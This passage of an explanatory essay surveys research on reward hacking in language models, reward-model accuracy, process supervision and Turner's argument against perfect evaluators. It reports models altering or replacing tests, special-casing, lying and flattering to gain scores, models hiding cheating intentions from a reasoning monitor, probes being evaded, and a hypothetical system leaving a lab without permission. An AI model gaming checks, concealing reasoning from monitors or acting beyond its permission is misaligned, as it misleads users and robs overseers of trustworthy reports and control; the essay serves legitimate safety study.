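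The perfect-labels experiment also discarded cheating answers, so nothing in its training data discouraged reasoning that often leads to cheating. Penalizing the cheating answers might have reduced the effect, but Azarbal and colleagues did not test this. The rise to 0.9% is also small. The unwanted behaviour in *Steering RL Training* was visible in the submitted code, so a stricter check of the output could have caught it.

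### Does cheating in use come from rewarded cheating?

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes leading models that altered tests or scoring code, or found existing answers, to get higher scores on programming and research tasks. METR did not reward the models for these scores. It took the behaviour as evidence that they had learned to cheat for reward in training and continued to cheat on similar tasks.

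Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 to calling such behaviour reward hacking. A deployed model that deletes a user's tests receives no reward for it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 might have been rewarded for cheating in training, but OpenAI might instead have trained it on tasks where cheating was impossible. In that case, training could still have made o3 pursue success ruthlessly, which could have led it to lie and cheat after deployment. Byrnes did not claim to know which had happened. He wanted people who attributed the behaviour to rewarded cheating to state that this was an assumption, because it might be false.

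*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) proposes separate names for two meanings of the term. Misspecified-reward exploitation results from training on a faulty reward, while task gaming is when a model cheats on a task the user gave it. The post notes that training a model on documents about reward hacking can cause task gaming even when no cheating is rewarded. It also mentions speculation that correct rewards could teach persistence, which might lead to cheating on tasks the model cannot solve. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) lists other traits that correct rewards might strengthen, such as creativity, a willingness to try unlikely solutions and attention to how an answer will be evaluated.

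*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It compares four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings that allowed cheating. In one setting, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The trained model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

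This result fits Byrnes's argument, but rewarded cheating could also produce it. The training data included coding problems, and the researchers do not know how often models cheated on them successfully. The larger increase in coding could therefore come from such cheating or from habits learned on honest solutions. Part of the increase also reflects greater ability, because some of the earlier models struggled to make enough progress on the complicated tasks to cheat at all.

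Developers' accounts support the usual explanation, at least for some models. Anthropic attributed special-casing by Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking during training, and OpenAI has reported that one of its reasoning models cheated during training. After a commenter pointed to these statements, Byrnes became more sympathetic to the view that rewarded cheating in training had contributed to o3's behaviour. He still objected to calling a model's behaviour in deployment "reward hacking".

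Correct rewards produced almost no cheating in the *Steering RL Training* run without a loophole, which is direct evidence against a strong version of Byrnes's hypothesis. But the run was short, used a small model that did not write out its reasoning first, and covered only one kind of task. A large model that trains on long, varied tasks has more opportunity to become persistent. Rewarded cheating also has limits as an explanation, because in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models that had learned to cheat on code carried this over to other tasks only to a limited extent.

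For models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewarded cheating is therefore the better-supported cause, but the evidence does not rule out that correct rewards also contribute. To measure their contribution, a developer would have to train a large reasoning model only on tasks known to have no exploitable errors, then test it on tasks that have them.

### Using the same effect to reduce cheating

If a model can learn to cheat from honest answers when an instruction to cheat is deleted from their prompts, the opposite change might train it more strongly towards honesty. Azarbal and colleagues tested this in a follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). They had models write answers under a prompt that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained them on those answers paired with a prompt that permitted it. Without making the reward more accurate,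 this reduced several kinds of misbehaviour that the reward wrongly favoured, including special-casing, lying to users and flattery.

A related method, inoculation prompting, leaves the bad answers in the training data but adds an instruction that asks for them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programs that passed a test shown in the prompt but failed others. When the training prompts included an instruction to cheat, the model cheated less once the instruction was removed and wrote correct programs more often. With two of the four instructions tested, the model did better than before training, although every training example was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

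*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that inoculation ties the bad behaviour to prompts that do not occur in normal use. In *Steering RL Training*, however, inoculation prompting gave only modest protection, varied a lot between runs, and somewhat reduced coding performance. Prompts that described the loophole explicitly were less likely to help against other kinds of cheating.

### Scoring the reasoning

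A more direct remedy is process supervision, which scores how the model reached its answer, whereas outcome supervision scores only the final result. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two in 2022 on school mathematics problems. Models trained with outcome supervision got about as many final answers right and needed fewer human labels. To get correct reasoning steps as well, the researchers had to use process supervision or a reward model that imitated it.

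Process supervision can also avoid rewarding a plan merely because it worked. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind train each step on an overseer's judgement of whether that step is a good idea, and rewards from later steps do not affect the training of earlier ones. A plan that the overseer does not understand or approve of therefore gets no reward, even if it would lead to a high score. However, the model may also fail to learn good strategies that the overseer does not recognize.

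Scoring the reasoning is also risky because a model can change its written reasoning without changing its behavior. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* describes an experiment in which OpenAI penalized reasoning that a monitor flagged as an intention to cheat. The model stopped writing down such intentions, but its cheating fell only slightly. The penalty mostly removed the evidence developers would use to detect cheating.

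A monitor can instead read the network's internal activity. *Steering RL Training* tested a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize cheating from this activity. Penalizing answers that the probe flagged eliminated cheating, although the probe was right only about 80% of the time. A monitor that checked answers against the real tests, but whose verdicts the researchers deliberately made wrong 10% of the time, left an average cheating rate of 15%. The probe may have responded to early signs of cheating that a check of the finished answer misses, though the researchers did not establish this. Earlier work has shown that models can learn to evade probes under enough training pressure.

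In the same experiments, less accurate monitors reduced coding performance, probably because they led to penalties for harmless parts of correct programs. Discarding flagged answers reduced performance less than penalizing them, but it also prevented less cheating. Some models also learned to exploit flaws in the monitors.

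## What better reward models can and cannot fix

Models can learn to exploit the flaws in an evaluator, so the natural response is to build a better one, whether it is a reward model, an automatic check or a panel of human judges. If the evaluator scores every output correctly, a policy can raise its score only by behaving better, so stronger optimization should improve behaviour. This approach is also practical because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and a developer can use the same evaluator to train several policies, choose among their answers and test them before release.

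The strategy depends on five premises:

- The evaluator is still right about the outputs that the policy produces late in training, after optimization has changed them.
- The policy sometimes produces the good behaviour, so that the evaluator can reward it.
- The updates turn the scores into the right changes within the available time.
- The network can represent the good behaviour and has the information it needs.
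- Whatever earns high scores in training also leads to good behaviour in use.

A better evaluator directly helps only the first premise hold, and each of the others has failed in experiments where the scores were correct. In the text puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, none of 90 runs learned a switch that the starting model had rarely seen. Rounding differences between two programs ruined training on mathematics. A simulated bird kept flying into a dark room because its model of the room was wrong. Models trained on questions whose answer was always A kept choosing A when it was wrong. Researchers designed most of these experiments to provoke a failure, so the results don't show how often the premises fail in ordinary training.

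Go is the closest we have to a full test of the strategy. The rules determine the winner of every game, so KataGo trained on a reward that was always correct about who won. This training made it much stronger than any human, but it still lost 97% of its games to a program that got it to form rings of stones.

### What reward errors cost

The case for better reward models starts with the damage that wrong scores do. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model scores these answers correctly. But one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it the highest possible score, although its true quality is −3. This reward model still ranks 99.8% of random pairs of answers correctly. The table shows what happens if a developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

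| Answers sampled (N) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one contains the trick | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | almost 100% |
| Average true quality of the chosen answer | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.7 | −3.0 |

As N grows, the score of the chosen answer keeps rising, but its true quality rises at first and then collapses. Researchers call this overoptimization. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trace the term to Gao and colleagues (2022) and, like them, use one reward model in place of human judgement and others as imperfect proxies for it. Training can produce the same pattern, as it sometimes did with the proxies that Razin and colleagues used.

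A better reward model would help in this example only if it detected the trick. The current one already scores ordinary answers perfectly, and a test on a few hundred random pairs would probably not reveal the problem.

The loophole in *Steering RL Training* shows how much a single error in an automatic check can matter. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to replace the function that tested its code in only 0.09% of answers. With the loophole open, the model learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. The trained models cheated in 79% of answers, and in another 14% they replaced the function even though their code was correct. Towards the end of some runs, correct answers became rarer.

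Either closing the loophole or penalizing every cheating answer prevented this. The penalized models solved more problems than the ones that never had a loophole, which the researchers did not expect and cannot firmly explain. Because the model, problems and algorithm were the same throughout, these runs are good evidence that a more accurate evaluator can prevent a serious failure.

An uncorrected error in one task could also affect others. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as highly generalizable, although when models learned to cheat on code through reinforcement learning alone, the cheating spread to other tasks only to a limited extent. The more widely such behavior spreads, the more a developer gains from finding errors early.

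### Choosing answers and training on them

How much an accurate evaluator helps depends on how a developer uses its scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfect ranking is enough for best-of-N sampling, because the top-ranked answer is always truly the best of the N.

This argument does not apply to policy gradient training, because training shifts the probabilities of answers instead of choosing one. The shifts depend on the gaps between scores, how likely each answer already was, and how the network's parameters link one answer to another. The effects also build up, because each update changes which answers the policy samples next, whereas best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged.

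Best-of-N sampling also lets an evaluator correct a policy while people are using it. Suppose a policy proves a certain kind of theorem in 1% of attempts, and a proof checker never makes a mistake. The chance of getting at least one valid proof is 50% with 69 attempts and 99% with 459. The checker rejects every invalid proof, so a policy that generalizes badly wastes computation but doesn't give users false proofs.

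This use demands more of the evaluator than training does. The evaluator has to be right in new situations, not only on the training data, and it has to judge each output before that output can do harm. This is possible for a proof but harder for a message or a purchase, because the results may become clear only after the system has acted.

### How well accuracy predicts results

If better reward models reliably produced better policies, a reward model's accuracy on a test set should predict how well a policy turns out. Wen and colleagues tested this with ten reward models built from the same network, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each one, they reversed the preferred answer in a different share of the training pairs. Each of the ten then took a turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement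 the proxy delivered:

$$\frac{J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*)-J^*(\pi_0)}$$

Here J* is the average ground truth reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized for the proxy, and π* is the policy optimized for the ground truth. If J* is 1 for π₀, 2 for π, and 3 for π*, optimizing for the proxy achieves half of the possible improvement.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. In most categories, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with PPO. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of up to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the ground truth.

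In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Each reward model scored the answers for relevance, factuality or completeness.

| Study | Accuracy and best-of-N results | Accuracy and results of training |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Correlation of 0.75 | Correlation of 0.61 |
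| Malik and colleagues | Correlation of 0.87 | Poor reward models do worse, decent ones all do about equally well |
| Shang and colleagues | Not tested | Correlation below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Chen and colleagues | Not tested | Best results at moderate accuracy |

In both studies that tested best-of-N sampling, reward model accuracy predicted the results of sampling better than the results of training. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models that scored higher on its benchmark gave larger best-of-N improvements in code and mathematics.

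The studies disagree more about training. One likely reason is that the reward models of Wen and colleagues shared a base network and differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had learned from. That makes accuracy a better guide to policy quality than it would be among reward models with different origins, like those Shang and colleagues used. The 90 combinations also involve only ten reward models, so they are not 90 independent pieces of evidence. Even in this favourable setting, reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

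Malik and colleagues found that how well a reward model matched the policy could matter more than its benchmark score. Their starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Training raised this to around 60 with any well-matched reward model that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark. But performance dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different branch of the same model family, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO. These mismatches explain why some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. They therefore advise developers to apply the method behind a successful reward model to their own policy instead of using the top model on a leaderboard. They regard a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for training.

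Chen and colleagues' claim that moderately accurate reward models produce the best policies has weaker support. Their most accurate reward models were right only about 69% of the time on relevance, 77% on factuality and 70% on completeness, so the experiment did not test nearly perfect evaluators. Three other reward models scored the resulting policies, and their accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% were barely higher than those of the best reward models being compared. Some policies may have scored well because the scoring models made errors in their favor. The reward models being compared had also been trained for very different lengths of time, from a few steps to several thousand, so accuracy was not the only difference between them.

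The studies also conflict over which answers a developer should use to measure accuracy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on a standard dataset, but inaccurate on the policy's own answers, worked poorly for training. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on answers from the model to be trained. Doing so slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results, from 0.61 to 0.65, but lowered the correlation with best-of-N results from 0.75 to 0.64.

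In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the quality of the answers used to test a reward model mattered more than which model wrote them. PPO results depended more on whether the reward model could tell very good answers from average ones, while best-of-N results depended more on whether it could tell average answers from poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO changes the policy more, so most of its later answers already look good. A reward model for PPO therefore needs to be accurate among answers that the starting policy rarely gives. Accuracy also predicted results better when the reward model was tested on more answers per prompt.

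### Which errors matter

Ranking accuracy counts all wrongly ordered pairs equally, but Shang and colleagues argue that some errors hardly affect training and others can even help. For example, a low score for a mediocre answer can stop the policy from settling on it. They also describe a harmful error less obvious than reward hacking, in which a bad answer wrongly receives a middling score. If the policy already gives that answer often, training can stall on it for a long time, even though the best answer still has the highest score.

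Errors in a reward model are usually harmless when they affect answers that the policy almost never gives. They are also usually harmless when the wrong score is below the policy's average, because training then makes the answer rarer, unless the answer is actually among the best.

Shang and colleagues prove that rare errors are harmless for a limited time, but the errors must be much rarer for the proof to cover longer training. Very rare errors can therefore still cause a collapse if training lasts long enough, as seems to have happened in the example with the trick. Suppose gradients are exact, feature vectors have length 1, rewards are wrong by up to 2, and the final policy may differ by at most 1% from what correct rewards would produce. The proof guarantees this for one unit of training time if the answers with wrong rewards start with a total probability below about 1 in 2.2 million,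 and for two units if that probability is below about 1 in 49 billion. Larger probabilities may also be safe, because these limits are sufficient but not necessary.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design a measure they call harm-aware accuracy. Suppose a test example has a preferred answer y⁺ and several rejected answers y₁⁻ to y_K⁻, and V is the average score that the reward model r gives to the policy's own answers to the same prompt. The example counts as correct if

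$$\max_k r(y_k^-)<\max\{r(y^+),\,V\}$$

Suppose the policy's average score is 0.5, the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one scores 0.3. The order is wrong, but the measure doesn't count this error because training will make both answers less likely. It would count the error if the rejected answer scored 0.7, because training would then make that answer more likely.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in ground truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and usually led to a better choice among the 13 reward models. Similar trends appeared with other prompts, a different ground truth model, and a GPT model as the judge. But the correlation remained below 0.4 for every version of the measure, and in some settings it was negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

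The measure also gives a perfect result to any reward model that scores every answer in the test set below the policy's own answers, however badly it ranks them. A developer choosing between reward models therefore still has to run short training experiments with the actual policy and check the results independently.

### The argument against seeking a perfect evaluator

Alex Turner argues against trying to build a perfect evaluator in the essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. The plan he opposes has three steps: capture what people want in a score that holds up even under extreme optimization, train the system on that score, and make that score the system's only goal.

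Turner's first objection is that aiming for high evaluations differs from aiming for the thing evaluated. Suppose a developer wants a system to make diamonds and gives it the goal of producing plans that an evaluator expects to yield many diamonds. The system then has an incentive to look for plans that fool the evaluator. A system whose goal is diamonds themselves has no such incentive, because fooling the evaluator wouldn't produce more diamonds. Turner is 95% confident that evaluators of real-world plans can always be fooled, because the number of possible plans is enormous and a very capable system would search them well.

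Building on his view of reward as reinforcement, Turner also compares a reward to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, although that is not the end goal.

Turner's third argument is that human brains have reward circuits, but human values are not simply a desire to activate them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, for example, is not seeking reward. Human values are the only example we have of values compatible with our own, and Turner concludes that they did not come from pairing a perfect evaluator with a mind devoted to its scores. He counts this as roughly one bit of evidence against the three-step plan, which would halve the odds in its favour.

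The first objection applies mainly to systems that deliberately pursue a high evaluation. A policy without that goal can still exploit an error, as Qwen3-4B did when ordinary training led it to replace the test function. Reward errors on the training data can therefore still do harm even if developers stop searching for a perfect evaluator. Turner accepts that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behaviour and penalize bad behaviour. For chess, he thinks a developer should simply reward winning. But he rejects the demand that a reward be right far outside normal experience.

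### Replies to Turner

Turner quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a source for the three-step plan, but Christiano clarified that the reward need not match human wishes exactly. In his view, the two need only agree closely on situations the system can bring about, so that the system cannot predict where they will differ.

Evan Hubinger, who helped develop the distinction between inner and outer alignment, offers another reply. Turner imagines a person who watches a robot through a window and rewards it for reaching a gold coin in a maze. The robot could fool the person by putting a fake picture in the window, but if training has made it want gold coins, it has no reason to. In a dialogue that Turner wrote and Hubinger called a reasonable account of his view, Hubinger agrees in principle but expects that in practice the developer would need further rewards to keep the robot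 from also wanting silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception.

A good evaluator can help even when all the existing scores are correct. In mazes that contain only gold coins, a perfect evaluator would not change any scores. But a developer who suspects that the robot pursues any metal disc can add silver coins and rely on the evaluator to score the new attempts correctly. If the evaluator were wrong in unusual mazes, these tests would be misleading. The automatic search for revealing levels by Abdel Sadek and colleagues also requires an evaluator that scores unusual levels correctly.

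Finding the hard cases is a separate problem from scoring them correctly. In Go, every attack that researchers discovered gave KataGo a correct game result to learn from, but KataGo still lost to new attacks after nine rounds of training against adversaries.

Turner worries that training on hard cases can also do damage. Suppose a system already cares about people, and an adversary makes it believe that someone is dying outside the laboratory and that asking permission to leave would take too long. The system leaves without permission, and the developer penalizes it. The penalty may make it less willing to help people in general.

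Whether a perfect evaluator would avoid this depends on what the designer wants. If leaving was the right decision given what the system believed, the penalty was a reward error. If the designer wants the system to ask permission in every case, the penalty was correct. It could still weaken the system's concern for people, because a correct score for an action does not determine which of the motives behind it will change.

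A developer can also use an evaluator to keep correcting a model after release, by scoring a sample of its outputs, finding situations that training missed, and training it further on them. This works well for mistakes that are frequent and reversible. It does little good if the first mistake is a disaster, or if a capable system can prevent further changes to itself. Turner thinks scores given late in the training of a very capable system may have no influence for the second reason, and he advises developers to concentrate on the earlier stages.

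A reader who reviewed the essay accepted Turner's account of what rewards do, but concluded that if rewards only shape a network and do not set its goals, developers have less control over the result than they hoped. In reply to a similar concern, Turner says researchers can learn to predict how rewards shape a network, though he does not expect a precise theory in time. The experiment in which a model learned to cheat from honest answers supports his view that labels alone do not determine what a model learns, but it does not show that developers can predict the effect well enough to do without accurate evaluators.

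### Finding the cause of a failure

Retraining with the ground truth as the reward is the most direct way to test whether a better reward model would help. If the failure disappears, errors in the original reward probably caused it, but if it remains, improving the reward model is unlikely to help.

This test can mislead. The two rewards may differ in variance as well as accuracy, so the developer should put them on the same scale and compare their variance on the policy's answers. The training runs must be long enough, because training on a proxy can at first raise the ground truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself. When good answers are rare, the results also depend on chance, so each reward needs several runs. And if the original reward was correct on all the training data, replacing it changes nothing, even if the policy fails in new situations.

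Ground truth scores are often too expensive to collect for a full training run. Experts can instead score a sample of answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the reward rose but the experts' scores did not, the policy has probably exploited an error in the reward model. If neither rose, the developer should look for another cause of the failure.

| Failure | What a perfect evaluator would change | Test | Remedy |
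|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is wrong on training answers | It would remove the cause | Train on the ground truth, or have experts check high-scoring answers | Correct the reward, penalize known exploits |
| The policy never samples the good behaviour | Nothing, because there is no success to score | Sample the starting policy many times and count the groups with a success | Easier related problems, partial solutions, more attempts |
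| Likely answers have almost equal rewards | Little, if their true values are also close | Measure the reward variance for each prompt | Wider gaps between scores, prompts of suitable difficulty |
| A mediocre answer crowds out the best one | Nothing, since correct rewards can cause this | Track the rate of fully correct answers as well as the average reward | Reward only full success, if the policy sometimes achieves it |
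| Training narrows the range of problems solved | Nothing | Compare pass@k before and after training, with many attempts | Stop earlier, protect prompts that the model rarely solves |
| Updates are biased, or two programs disagree | Nothing | Compare the programs' probabilities, repeat the run with matching ones | Remove the length bias, correct or avoid the mismatch |
| Training leaves out important situations | It would score them correctly once someone finds them | Search for failures with an adversary | Add the missing cases, vary the data and opponents |
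| The learner is too limited | Nothing, and a different reward may work better | Fine-tune a copy on a few demonstrations, put missing facts in the prompt | A larger or partly reset network, more information, credit for admitting ignorance |
| An unintended goal earns the same reward | Nothing on the existing data, but it would score new cases correctly | Change features that stayed fixed in training | Add situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour |
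| Correct answers reinforce unwanted reasoning | Nothing, if it scores only the answer | Train on the same answers with and without the reasoning | Score the steps, penalize cheating instead of discarding it |

Before spending money on a better reward model, a developer can run several of these tests without further training. They can sample the starting policy, measure the reward variance and compare the two programs' probabilities. A run can also have more than one fault. If the ground truth reward removes the cheating but the policy still solves no new problems, there is a second fault that the better reward didn't fix.
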